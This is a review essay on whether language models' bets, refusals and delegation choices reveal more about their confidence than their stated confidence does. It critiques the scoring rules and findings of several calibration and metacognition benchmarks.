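The method, called post-decision wagering, comes from research on consciousness. A person makes a decision and then bets on it, winning the stake if the decision was correct and losing it otherwise (Persaud, 2009, *Post-decision wagering*). If people decide correctly more often than chance but don't bet more on their correct decisions, they seem to have knowledge that they are unaware of. The review *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* lists claimed advantages of this method over asking people how sure they are, including that the prospect of money gives people a reason to use knowledge they would be too cautious to claim in words.

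The psychologists who introduced the method in 2007 used it with a patient with blindsight, who could respond correctly to things in the blind part of his visual field. After correct responses there, he chose the high wager 48 percent of the time. Because this was no better than chance, they took it as evidence that he was unaware of what he had seen.

The objection is that a stake also depends on how much someone dislikes losing. In *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, Fleming and Dolan (2010) tested this with 13 people, who decided whether a briefly shown string of letters was a word and then chose either a low wager of 50 pence or a high wager that varied between £1 and £10. As the high wager grew, people chose it less often after correct answers, although they were no worse at recognizing words. A model in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains, on average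 by a factor of 2.74, could explain this.

A simplified version of that model shows how much this matters. Someone who counts losses $\lambda$ times as heavily as gains should choose the high wager only if

$$p > \lambda(1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

where $p$ is the probability of being right. With $\lambda = 2.74$, the threshold is 0.73. The values for individual participants ranged from 1.94 to 4.53, which would put their thresholds anywhere from 0.66 to 0.82. Two people who are both 75 percent sure could therefore bet differently.

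Larger stakes mostly made people more cautious without making their bets less informative. But for the hardest strings to see, larger stakes also made people worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, compared bets with words. They had 70 students memorize strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judge whether new strings followed the same rules. After each judgement, 40 of the students wagered one or two sweets, and the other 30 said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. Answers with a two-sweet wager were 10.5 percentage points more accurate than those with a one-sweet wager. In the other group, "sure" answers were 15.2 points more accurate than "guessing" answers. The two differences were statistically indistinguishable, but the data ruled out an advantage of more than 2 points for wagers.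 Wagers were less informative among students who were more averse to risk, but there was no such pattern for words.

So in this experiment, people's bets did not reveal more than their words. Some of the dispute is about whether wagers measure consciousness, which doesn't matter here. *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* states a position in its title that would suit the study of language models well, because the bets are supposed to measure metacognition.

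### Why the best stake can hide a difference

Dienes and Seth also point out that anyone with any confidence in an answer should choose the highest wager. This follows from the payoff. Suppose a model stakes $w$ points, from 1 to 10, and wins or loses that amount. If its probability of being right is $p$, its expected gain is

$$pw-(1-p)w = w(2p-1).$$

Every extra point staked raises the expected gain when $p$ is above 0.5, because the expression in brackets is then positive, and lowers it when $p$ is below 0.5.

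| Probability of being right | Expected gain at stake 1 | Expected gain at stake 5 | Expected gain at stake 10 | Best stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 10 |

If a model has a probability of 0.9 on every history question and 0.6 on every mathematics question, it should stake 10 on each. Equal stakes would then show that the model bets well, and would be no evidence that it is unaware of the difference between the two subjects.

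Average stakes can even put the domains in the wrong order. Suppose the model bets perfectly and has a 0.95 probability of being right on 80 percent of history questions and 0.3 on the rest. Its accuracy in history is 0.82, and its average stake is 8.2. In mathematics, it has a 0.6 probability of being right on every question, so its accuracy is only 0.6, but its average stake is 10. The average stake reflects how often the model is more likely to be right than wrong, which is related to accuracy but not the same.

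People usually vary their stakes with their confidence, even when the payoff gives them no reason to. In an earlier experiment that Dienes and Seth describe, people could wager one, two or three tokens, and their answers were more accurate when they wagered two than when they wagered one. Stakes that rise with accuracy are therefore good evidence that the bettor can tell which answers are more likely to be correct, but constant stakes are poor evidence that the bettor can't.

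### A payoff that rewards accurate stakes

A different payoff can solve this problem. Let the model choose a stake $s$ between 0 and 1. It receives $s$ if its answer is correct, and pays $s^2/2$ whether or not it is correct. Its expected payoff is

$$E(s)=ps-\frac{s^2}{2}, \qquad E'(s)=p-s.$$

The derivative is zero at $s=p$ and the second derivative is −1, so this is the maximum. To earn as many points as possible, a model should stake exactly its probability of being right, which is 0.9 in history and 0.6 in mathematics.

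If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the payoff equals

$$sy-\frac{s^2}{2}=\frac{y}{2}-\frac{(s-y)^2}{2}.$$

The stake affects only the second term, which is half the squared error of a forecast. Offering a well-designed bet is therefore the same as asking for a probability and scoring it by its squared error. Any difference between the model's bets and its stated confidence must come from how the model responds to the offer of points.

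The incentive is also weak near the best stake. Staking $s$ instead of $p$ lowers the average score by $(s-p)^2/2$, so a model with a probability of 0.9 that stakes 1 loses only 0.005 points per question. The payoff doesn't remove risk aversion either. A right answer scores $s$ points more than a wrong one, so a cautious bettor would still stake somewhat less than $p$. Dienes and Seth introduced "no-loss gambling" to avoid this problem in people, by letting them bet either on their own answer or on a random process.

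### Bets in eight domains

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) used bets with language models on a large scale. The benchmark has 5,000 multiple-choice questions, 625 in each of eight domains: arithmetic, spatial, temporal, linguistic, logical, social, factual and procedural. Language models wrote the questions, and Wang kept those for which at least two of three checking models agreed on the answer. The study covers 16 models, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

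Each question went to a model in five separate conversations, which Wang calls channels:

- The model answered and staked 1 to 10 points, to win or lose.
- It could answer or take a guaranteed point for skipping the question.
- It chose between an easier question and a harder one with higher stakes.
- It could use a calculator or search engine, ask an expert, or flag the question for review.
- It answered freely, and Wang counted signs of uncertainty such as hedging words.

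The first channel uses the linear bet. Wang acknowledges that this payoff doesn't reward honest stakes and bases the main conclusions on other measures. But the study also rescales the stakes to run from 0 to 1, treats them as probabilities, and reports expected calibration errors of 0.083 to 0.526. A perfect bettor would do badly on this measure. If it had a 0.6 probability of being right on every question, it would always stake 10, which counts as 100 percent confidence, and its calibration error would be 0.40.

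Wang also gave each model feedback on its answers in one domain, then compared its stakes there with its stakes in an unrelated domain. For most models the difference was close to zero, which Wang interprets as a failure to learn from experience. That may be right, but a perfect bettor whose confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.6 wouldn't change its stake either.

Stakes can change for other reasons. When Wang added a claim that experts agreed on an answer, Llama 3.1 8B's stakes moved by about 41 percent of the scale on average.

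### The MIRROR gap

The benchmark's main measure of self-knowledge is the "MIRROR gap". With $A_d^{\text{bet}}$ for a model's accuracy in domain $d$ when it bets and $A_d^{\text{free}}$ for its accuracy when it answers freely, the gap is

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_d \left|A_d^{\text{bet}}-A_d^{\text{free}}\right|.$$

The formula doesn't include how much the model stakes, so a model that stakes 10 on every right answer and 1 on every wrong one has the same gap as a model that does the opposite.

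Wang's gap seems to measure how much a model's accuracy depends on the format of the question. In the published results, all 16 models answered more questions correctly when they had to bet. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, went from 49.9 to 76.7 percent. Wang concludes from the positive gaps that every model is overconfident when it bets, but the gap is an average of absolute differences, so it can never be negative.

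An appendix tests part of this explanation. Wang gave three models 200 questions in the same layout as the betting prompt, but asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 10 instead of a stake. Average accuracy was 56.6 percent with free answers, 60.6 percent with the rating and 70.7 percent with the bet. Wang attributes 72 percent of the gap between free answers and bets to the bet itself. However, the accuracies for those two conditions come from only about 125 of the 200 questions, so the choice of questions could explain some of the difference. Even if betting did improve accuracy, that wouldn't show that models know which domains they are stronger in.

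### Whether models fail to act on what they know

Wang mainly argues that models partly know their relative strengths but don't act on this knowledge. Wang bases this on an experiment with 597 tasks, each with two parts from different domains. A model could complete a part on its own, use a tool or defer to someone else. Wang classed a domain as weak for a model if the model's free-answer accuracy there was below its median across the eight domains. The *confident failure rate* is the share of parts from weak domains that the model completed on its own and got wrong.

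| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about the model's strengths | 0.600 |
| The model sees its own scores by domain | 0.605 |
| The model sees its scores and instructions for using them | 0.514 |
| An outside program decides, using the scores | 0.143 |

Despite its name, the rate doesn't depend on any measure of confidence. This matters because a model can only fail to act on a belief it has. Suppose a model gets 40 percent of spatial questions right but believes it gets 80 percent right. If it attempts a spatial task on its own and fails, the attempt was still consistent with its belief. To show a gap between knowing and doing, Wang would have to define weak domains by what the model believes about them, instead of by its actual accuracy.

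The fall to 0.143 is large partly because of how the rate is defined. The outside program takes weak-domain parts away from the model, and a part the model doesn't complete can't count as a confident failure. In a separate comparison, sending all such parts elsewhere necessarily reduced the rate to zero.

The share of all parts that end up correct is more informative, but it depends on how often whoever takes over a part gets it right. In Wang's test, the people and tools that took over were right about half the time, and this share rose from 37 to 47 percent. It would have reached 72 percent if they had always been right.

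The result in the second row is more relevant to domain reports. Models that could see their own accuracy by domain failed just as often as before. The scores did have a small effect in another analysis, where the 11 models completed 84.7 percent of parts on their own when they saw their scores, compared with 89.8 percent when they didn't. With instructions, the figure fell to 76.5 percent. This suggests that even a correct domain report might do little to change a model's behavior unless the model is told how to use it. But Wang supplied the scores, so this can't show that models ignore knowledge of their own.

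A further index is meant to capture the gap between knowing and doing:

$$\text{index} = \text{MIRROR gap} - (1-\text{confident failure rate}).$$

The index falls as the failure rate falls, which conflicts with Wang's interpretation of a negative value as a sign that the model "knows better than it acts". A model with a gap of 0.17 that never failed in this way would score −0.83 and appear to have a severe problem. DeepSeek-V3 has the highest index, at 0.279, although it failed on every weak-domain part according to the main results. Wang treats the index as a secondary diagnostic and bases the main claim on the four conditions.

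Before the study, Wang also planned to test whether the MIRROR gap predicts confident failures after controlling for accuracy. It doesn't (partial correlation −0.044). Wang takes this as further evidence that knowing and doing are separate, but a simpler explanation is that the gap doesn't measure knowledge.

One experiment in the benchmark comes closest to linking signals of confidence with strength in each domain. It uses about 150 tasks that require a skill from a domain without naming the domain. Wang correlated each model's accuracy in the hidden domain with its stakes and other signals on these tasks. The scores for 11 models ranged from 0.019 to 0.175, while unrelated signals would score about 0.065 by chance. Each score averages absolute correlations, so a model that staked more in its weak domains would score as well as one that staked more in its strong domains. The results only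 weakly support the claim that the models have some knowledge of their domain strengths, but they don't rule it out.

Wang also asked models to state their confidence on tasks that combine two domains. In the larger version of this experiment, every model's average confidence was above 0.73, while its accuracy was below 0.54. The confidence estimates may not have accounted for the need to get both parts right. If the chance of success is 0.7 on each part and the parts are independent, it is only 0.49 on the whole task.

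Some of the numbers in the study also disagree with each other:

| Quantity | In the text | From the main results table |
|---|---|---|
| Average confident failure rate at baseline | 0.600 | 0.655 |
| Highest confident failure rate at baseline | 0.937 | 1.000 |
| Smallest MIRROR gap | 0.074 | 0.102 |
| Range of accuracy with free answers | 0.235–0.499 | 0.279–0.513 |

Some of these differences may come from using different subsets of tasks or models. The headline reduction of 76 percent is harder to explain. The outside program operated in only two of the experiment's three settings, and Wang reports a reduction of about 60 percent in each. The baseline for the 76 percent figure may have included the third setting, in which models had no tools and failed more often. An appendix that compares three definitions of a weak domain, including the main one, gives reductions of 53 to 61 percent.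 Outside control reduces this kind of failure in every version, but the size of the reduction is unclear.

### Whether the channels agree

If stakes, refusals, choices of difficulty, use of tools and hedging all reflected the same confidence, they would identify the same questions as difficult. Wang measured this by correlating each pair of channels across questions and averaging the ten correlations. An appendix gives the results for eight models:

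| Model | Average correlation between channels |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.356 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.165 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.110 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.096 |
| Mistral Large | 0.071 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.012 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.031 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.061 |

Wang concludes that the channels agree on which questions are hard. This is plausible for DeepSeek-R1, but the average over the eight models is only 0.09, and three of the values are near zero or negative. The table also includes Qwen3-235B, which Wang elsewhere says was excluded because every request to it failed.

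Low agreement means that ranking questions by stakes would usually give a very different order from ranking them by refusals or hedging. At most one of these orders can be a good guide to the model's confidence, and agreement alone can't show which. The models may still have information about their correctness, because each channel has its own payoff, and a model that always stakes 10 or never skips a question produces no variation to correlate.

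### Models that always choose the same wager

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 54 open-weight models, with up to 141 billion parameters, on text versions of 13 psychological experiments, including Dienes and Seth's task with letter strings and sweets. The models classified 59.5 percent of the strings correctly on average, compared with 65.0 percent for people.

Of the 54 models, 37 made the same wager every time, so their wagers couldn't show which answers they were more confident in. Twenty-nine always chose the low wager and eight always chose the high one. The 37 include some of the best performers. Gemma 3 27B classified 86.7 percent of the strings correctly but always wagered one sweet. Under the payoff in the human experiment, it would have won an average of 0.73 sweets per string, half of what it would have won by always wagering two.

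As the derivation above shows, always choosing the high wager can be the best strategy, so the eight models that did so may have been betting well. Always choosing the low wager is harder to defend in a model that is usually right. In a person, it might show extreme caution. To test what it means in models, Hou and colleagues reran 51 models with the wagers labelled A and B, once with A as the low wager and once with A as the high one.

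A model that chose by amount would switch letters when the labels were swapped. Only seven models did so on at least 80 percent of their wagers, while 30 chose the same letter at least 90 percent of the time. Those 30 included 21 of the 36 models in the rerun that had always chosen the same wager before. Hou and colleagues conclude that constant wagers mostly reflect a preference for a label. This explanation clearly fits a little over half of the constant models, and the others' wagers may have different causes.

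A researcher who saw only the first run could easily have concluded that Gemma 3 27B could not distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The same label preference could distort a comparison of domains. If the prompt for law questions listed the high wager first and the prompt for history questions listed it second, a model might appear more confident in law only because of that order.

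Hou and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probabilities, using French questions with two options. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.573 across the models, compared with 0.714 for people. For the 41 models with enough usable token probabilities, the AUROC was 0.763 for token probabilities and 0.569 for stated confidence on the same questions. Token probabilities did better in 39 of these models. This broadens the support for Kumaran and colleagues' earlier finding that token probabilities can contain information that a model's words don't.

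The study does not show whether bets also contain that information, because the models wagered on a different task. But their wagers were so often constant that they could hardly have been more informative than words. Larger models did better at stating their confidence, and the nine with at least 27 billion parameters came close to people on average, though four of those nine still always chose the same wager.

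### Betting against stated beliefs

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues tested whether models bet in line with the confidence they express. They used 366 questions about future events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. They asked each of seven models to state the probability of an event, and separately read its token probabilities for "true" and "false". Then they gave the model $100 and the Metaculus forecast as the market price, and asked it to form its own estimate and bet.

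If the market price of "yes" is $q$ and the model believes the probability of "yes" is $p$, its best bet is "yes" when $p$ is above $q$ and "no" when $p$ is below $q$. Suppose the price is 0.45 and the model believes the probability is 0.70. A dollar on "yes" pays 1/0.45 dollars if the event happens, so its expected profit is 0.70/0.45 − 1, or about 56 cents. A dollar on "no" would lose about 45 cents on average.

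To maximize its expected money, the model should bet the whole $100 on "yes". Pal and colleagues also told models to maximize the logarithm of their money, which makes large losses more costly. The best bet on "yes" is then a fraction of the capital:

$$\frac{p-q}{1-q}=\frac{0.70-0.45}{0.55}\approx 0.45.$$

This design avoids the main problem with a linear bet at even odds. The side the model chooses shows whether its belief is above or below the price, and offering several prices would narrow the range. If a model bet on its own success in law at a price of 0.8 but against it at 0.9, its belief would lie between those prices.

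Most of the models made such bets well when the probability was obvious. On the toss of a fair coin, with a price of 0.25 or 0.75 for heads, GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models always made the best bet. Only Gemma 2 9B ever chose the wrong side. The models did this even though one of the worked examples in the prompt wrongly recommended a bet of $13.30 on "no" where the formula gives $40.

On the real questions, the models often bet on the wrong side given their own stated beliefs. None chose the right side more than 79 percent of the time in any version of the experiment, and the GPT models chose the wrong side in most cases. When the goal was to maximize the logarithm, most models' bets were further from the best bet, on average, than a bet of zero.

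One possible explanation is that the models treated the market price as evidence and changed their estimates, but moving only partway toward the price can't explain a bet against their first estimate. A model that starts at 0.70 and lowers its estimate to 0.55 after seeing a price of 0.45 should still bet on "yes". It should bet on "no" only if its estimate falls below 0.45. This could happen by chance if its first estimate was close to the price, since even a small change would then reverse the best bet.

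The models may also have formed a new belief when they bet. The researchers told them to estimate the probability again and let them reason about it, but allowed only a single-letter answer when measuring token probabilities. Each model chose the same side under the two goals about 90 percent of the time, so the bets weren't random and may have reflected a stable belief that differed from the one the researchers had recorded.

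Pal and colleagues consider that the measures of confidence may miss what the model acts on, or that the model may have no single fixed belief. Their experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. It also can't show that bets reveal more than words, because the analysis compares the bets with the models' beliefs rather than with the outcomes of the events. If the outcomes had matched the bets more often than the stated probabilities implied, that would be evidence that the bets contained extra information.

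The size of the mismatch varies with the kind of action. In another experiment, a user told the model its answer was wrong, and Pal and colleagues checked whether the model was more likely to keep answers it was more confident in. They divided the answers into ten groups by token-probability confidence and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and how often the model kept its answer. Averaged over four sets of questions, the correlation was 0.84 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for GPT-4o mini and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barkan and colleagues also found that models' decisions to accept programming contracts were roughly consistent with their stated chances of success.

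Better calibrated models were not clearly more consistent. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the experiments. Pal and colleagues suggest that acting on one's confidence is largely a separate ability from calibration, but correlations over seven models are too imprecise to establish this. The models are also fairly old, and newer ones may behave differently.

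### Comparing stakes with domain reports

None of the studies cited here compares a model's stated ranking of its domains with its average stakes in the same domains. Wang reports stakes in eight domains but doesn't compare them with what the model says about its strengths in those domains. Hou and colleagues report wagers on only one task, and the bets in Pal and colleagues' study concern future events rather than the model's own accuracy.

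The comparison would be fairly easy to make. Suppose a researcher uses the payoff that rewards accurate stakes and gets these invented results:

| | History | Law | Mathematics | Shape error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | |
| Domain report | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.111 |
| Average stake | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.029 |

The model's stakes rank the domains correctly and have a much lower shape error than its report. This would be evidence that the model can use information about its strengths that it leaves out of its report.

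But the model would see each question before betting on it, whereas it would report its strengths by domain without seeing any questions. A fairer test would have the model bet before seeing the question, knowing only that it will be about law. If the stakes still matched its accuracy better than its report did, the difference couldn't come from reading the question.

The researcher would also need ordinary confidence ratings for the same questions, in the same format. Without them, the researcher couldn't tell whether betting had any effect or whether any judgement about single questions would have done as well. Wang collected such ratings for three models in the test of question format, but used them only to compare the accuracy of the answers.

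A second model should also bet on the first model's answers. If its stakes tracked the first model's accuracy across domains as well as the first model's own stakes did, the bets would reflect what is hard for models in general, and would not be evidence that the first model has knowledge of its own strengths.

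## Whether opting out and delegating reveal more than words

Researchers can let a model decline a question or pass it to someone else instead of asking it to state its confidence as a number. Like bets, these choices can show that a model uses information about its chances of answering correctly, even if it doesn't describe that information.

### Tests that animals can decline

Psychologists developed this method for animals, which can't say they don't know something. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes the classic task, in which an animal can either attempt a problem for a large reward or opt out for a small guaranteed one. Suppose a correct answer earns four pellets, a wrong one earns nothing, and opting out earns two. An attempt with probability $p$ of being right earns $4p$ pellets on average, so the animal should opt out whenever $p$ is below 0.5.

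*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment in which Hampton tested how well macaques could match a picture to one they had seen earlier. Their accuracy fell as the delay between the two pictures grew, and they declined tests after long delays. In a related experiment, macaques chose between two icons after responding. One icon gave a large reward if the response was correct and nothing otherwise, and the other always gave a small reward. The macaques chose the risky icon more often after correct responses.

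An animal might also behave this way without judging its memory, by learning that tests after a long delay usually go badly and declining all of them. The animals typically need many hundreds of trials before they use the option strategically, which is enough to learn such a rule. *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* notes that researchers disagree about how to interpret these results, although the animals clearly avoid the trials they are most likely to fail.

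If a model followed a rule of declining mathematics questions because it tends to fail at them, that rule would contain useful information about its domain strengths, even if the model could not estimate its uncertainty about any particular question.

### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the method for language models. He tested 17 models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5 without extended reasoning and Claude Opus 4.1, in three steps:

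1. The model answers every question on its own. This baseline shows which questions it gets right and, for some models, how it distributes its probability over the options.
2. The model sees 50 other questions from the same set, with its own answers and a record of which ones a fictional teammate got right. It gets no feedback on its own answers.
3. For each new question, the model either answers or delegates to the teammate. Its goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible.

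A model should delegate whenever its own chance of being right is lower than the teammate's. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance on half the questions and a 0.3 chance on the other half, and the teammate has a 0.6 chance on all of them. Each would get 60 percent right alone. If the model delegates only the harder half, the team will get 75 percent right.

The questions came from GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on many topics. Ackerman also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA to separate the effects of subject matter and format.

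To score the choices, he correlated them with whether the model had answered the same questions correctly at baseline. A model could do well on this measure just by delegating questions that look hard, so he used a partial correlation, which removes whatever a set of control variables can predict. The controls were the subject or topic, the experts' difficulty rating or the type of answer, the question's length, and its share of non-alphabetic characters. Where a model's token probabilities were available, he added the model's guess of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

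The highest partial correlation for any model on any of the four question sets was 0.3. Many models scored significantly above zero on at least one set, but few did so on all four. Newer models tended to do better.

Baseline correctness is an imperfect yardstick, because a model can be lucky or confidently wrong. In the baseline test, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. Even a model that made perfect use of such a signal would often delegate the wrong questions. Ackerman therefore also compared the choices with the *entropy* of the baseline probabilities,

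$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all the options are equally likely. This shows how well a model's choices follow its uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty is justified. The partial correlations were higher here, at nearly 0.5 for the best model.

The models' choices about when to delegate improved the results very little. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did better than both the model and the teammate would have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

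### Which cues the models followed

The models' choices often depended at least as much on features of the question as on their own uncertainty. In Ackerman's analysis, descriptions of the questions combined with the models' guesses about college-educated people predicted delegation about as well as correctness or entropy did, and sometimes better.

Nearly 30 percent of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with *higher* accuracy at baseline. For example, several models delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they had done better than average on those questions. This is one of the few results here about strengths in a type of question, and it suggests that the models misjudged theirs. They may have assumed that numerical answers are hard because people find them hard to remember.

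The explanations that some models gave without being asked were unreliable too. Claude Opus 4.1 often justified its choice by citing its score on the 50 earlier questions, which the prompt didn't contain. One reply put the score at 11 right, and others put it at 32 right or 32 wrong.

Comparing question sets can also be misleading. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the game, measured how much delegating improved accuracy. Eight of 11 models improved significantly on the multiple-choice science questions but only two on the short factual questions, so the models' self-assessment seemed better in science. However, much of this difference came from how readily they delegated. GPT-4o delegated too few of the factual questions, while Grok 3 and Claude 3 Haiku delegated too many. Some models also changed correct answers to wrong ones between the baseline and the game.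 The differences between question sets were much smaller when the report correlated choices with correctness instead. In the later paper, neither the type of question nor the format made a significant difference.

### Delegating compared with stated confidence

Ackerman also asked the models whose token probabilities are available how confident they were of getting each question right. In most cases, their decisions in the game tracked baseline entropy more closely than their stated confidence did. Stated confidence depended more on surface features of the question.

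This supports the idea that a model's choices can reveal more than its words, but the comparison is with entropy rather than correctness. Ackerman doesn't report whether delegation or stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

The framing of the choice also seems to matter. In a simpler game without a teammate, the models could pass on a question or answer it, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong. Their decisions followed their estimates of what people would know significantly more closely in this game than in the Delegate Game. Ackerman suggests that a teammate gives the model a reason to stop relying on its general sense of difficulty, because it has to consider two different performers.

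One objection is that delegating may not require any judgement about confidence. The model chooses between writing an answer and writing the token for "delegate", so it could delegate simply because no answer has much probability. Ackerman tested this in a version where the model first chose only whether to answer, and saw the question again later if it chose to answer. The correlations with entropy were smaller but mostly remained, so competition between tokens may explain part of the effect but probably not all.

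### Which kind of confidence predicts refusals

Kumaran and colleagues compared stated confidence and token probabilities more directly by testing how well each predicts whether a model will decline to answer. In the first of four phases, they recorded both kinds of confidence on the 1,000 factual questions described earlier. In the second, they added the option not to answer. Their prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct answer.

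The table shows how often each model refused in the second phase and how well its confidence from the first phase predicted those refusals. The last three columns give a pseudo-R², which measures how much better the predictions are than those based only on the model's overall refusal rate. A value of 0 means no improvement. All three columns include the same controls for difficulty, topic and the availability of relevant information on Wikipedia.

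| Model | Refused | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

In these models, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than token probabilities did, but the two predicted refusals about equally well. Using both together predicted refusals better than using either alone. The models' refusals therefore seem to share some of the errors in their stated confidence.

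*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) builds on this finding with a similar design and argues that stated confidence and the later decision to answer reflect the same internal state. If so, a model's stated confidence may better predict whether it will stick with an answer than whether the answer is right.

GPT-4o's refusals were not very selective. It got 63.7 percent of the questions right when it had to answer them all, and 69.1 percent of those it chose to answer. The AUROCs given earlier allow a rough estimate of how well it could have chosen using its confidence, assuming that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers. If GPT-4o had answered the same number of questions but chosen those with the highest token probabilities, it would have got about 82 percent right, compared with about 67 percent if it had chosen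 those with the highest stated confidence. So its refusals used only a small part of the information in its token probabilities, and were hardly better than its stated confidence at picking out the questions it would get right.

Probes on Gemma's activations gave similar results. Activations from the first phase, before the model had the option to refuse, predicted later refusals well even after the researchers accounted for both kinds of confidence (AUROC 0.77). But this extra information doesn't seem to be about correctness. When the researchers took a probe for correctness and removed what the two kinds of confidence could explain, the remainder predicted refusals no better than chance (AUROC 0.51).

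### Changing confidence inside the model

These results are correlations, so Kumaran and colleagues also altered Gemma's activations. They selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them, its preferred answer was much more probable than the option of not answering, and on the other 25 it was only slightly more probable. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave them a direction that they could add to or subtract from Gemma's activations while it processed 500 other questions.

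Gemma refused about 28 percent of the questions without intervention, 66.5 percent when the researchers subtracted the direction most strongly, and 7.0 percent when they added it most strongly. This shows that activations along this direction help cause refusals.

Whether the direction represents confidence is less certain. It is derived from how far the best answer leads *not answering*, so it could partly represent a general willingness to answer. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67 percent of the effect to a shift in probability from refusing to the real answers, and 26 percent to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. But the model always chose the option with the highest probability, so a shift in probability away from refusing almost automatically means fewer refusals. This analysis therefore can't show whether the model became more sure of its answers or just more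 willing to give them.

Accuracy changed much less than the refusal rate. Gemma got 59.2 percent of its answers right when it answered a third of the questions, and 53.7 percent when it answered 93 percent of them.

In the last phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold, which varied from 0 to 100 percent. The models refused more often as the threshold rose, and their confidence from the first phase still helped predict which questions they would refuse. But the models didn't apply the thresholds literally. When GPT-4o's token probabilities implied 80 percent confidence, it was already as likely to refuse as to answer at a threshold of about 46 percent.

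### The withdraw delta

A model can also decide after answering whether to stand by its answer. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested this with 20 models and 524 items in six tasks. In five of the tasks, the model answered a question and then chose between KEEP and WITHDRAW, and between BET and NO_BET. These choices had no stated stakes. The main measure is the *withdraw delta*:

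$$\Delta = P(\text{withdraw}\mid\text{wrong}) - P(\text{withdraw}\mid\text{right}).$$

Suppose a model gets 80 questions right and 20 wrong, then withdraws 8 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. It has withdrawn 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, so its withdraw delta is 50 percentage points. If it withdraws nothing or everything, the delta is zero.

Eight models had an average withdraw delta of at least 15 points, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest at 39.4. Five models, including four versions of Gemini, kept at least 95 percent of their answers on average and had withdraw deltas near zero. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91 to 99 percent of its answers in each of the five tasks, although in four of them every answer that counted towards its score was correct.

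### How a fixed policy hides knowledge

Cacioli interprets the habit of keeping every answer as consistent with monitoring without control, meaning that the model detects its errors but doesn't act on them. But because the choice never varies, it is equally consistent with a model that doesn't detect its errors at all.

For example, suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 in all its right answers and 0.6 in all its wrong ones. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but its withdraw delta depends entirely on the confidence threshold for keeping an answer.

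| Confidence required to keep an answer | Right answers withdrawn | Wrong answers withdrawn | Withdraw delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0% | 100% | +100 |
| 0.95 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A model may have a good reason to follow a fixed policy. In Cacioli's sixth task, the model could answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint for at most half credit, or decline for a quarter. A hint is therefore never worth taking if the model has a better than even chance of answering correctly without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6 percent of the time. Cacioli interprets this as a failure to regulate its behavior, but the model scored 0.91 out of 1 on the task, so answering directly was the best choice on most questions.

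In other cases, a fixed policy loses many points. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100 and found that models kept answering even when the penalty was high. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses 100, and declining earns nothing. A model that is 90 percent sure should decline, because answering would lose it 9.1 points on average. The models would have lost far fewer points if they had answered only when their stated confidence justified it, so their stated confidence contained useful information that their choices didn't show.

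The policy can also depend on the wording of the request. When Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma the threshold instructions that had worked for GPT-4o, it refused less than 5 percent of the questions at thresholds below 80 percent. With 13 of the 20 paraphrases they then tried, Gemma refused more than 80 percent of the questions at the highest threshold. As with the constant wagers in *CogBattery*, the lack of variation under the first wording was weak evidence of what the model could do.

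### Single questions and whole domains

These experiments show that many models are somewhat sensitive to how likely they are to answer a single question correctly, but provide little evidence that models know which domains they are stronger in.

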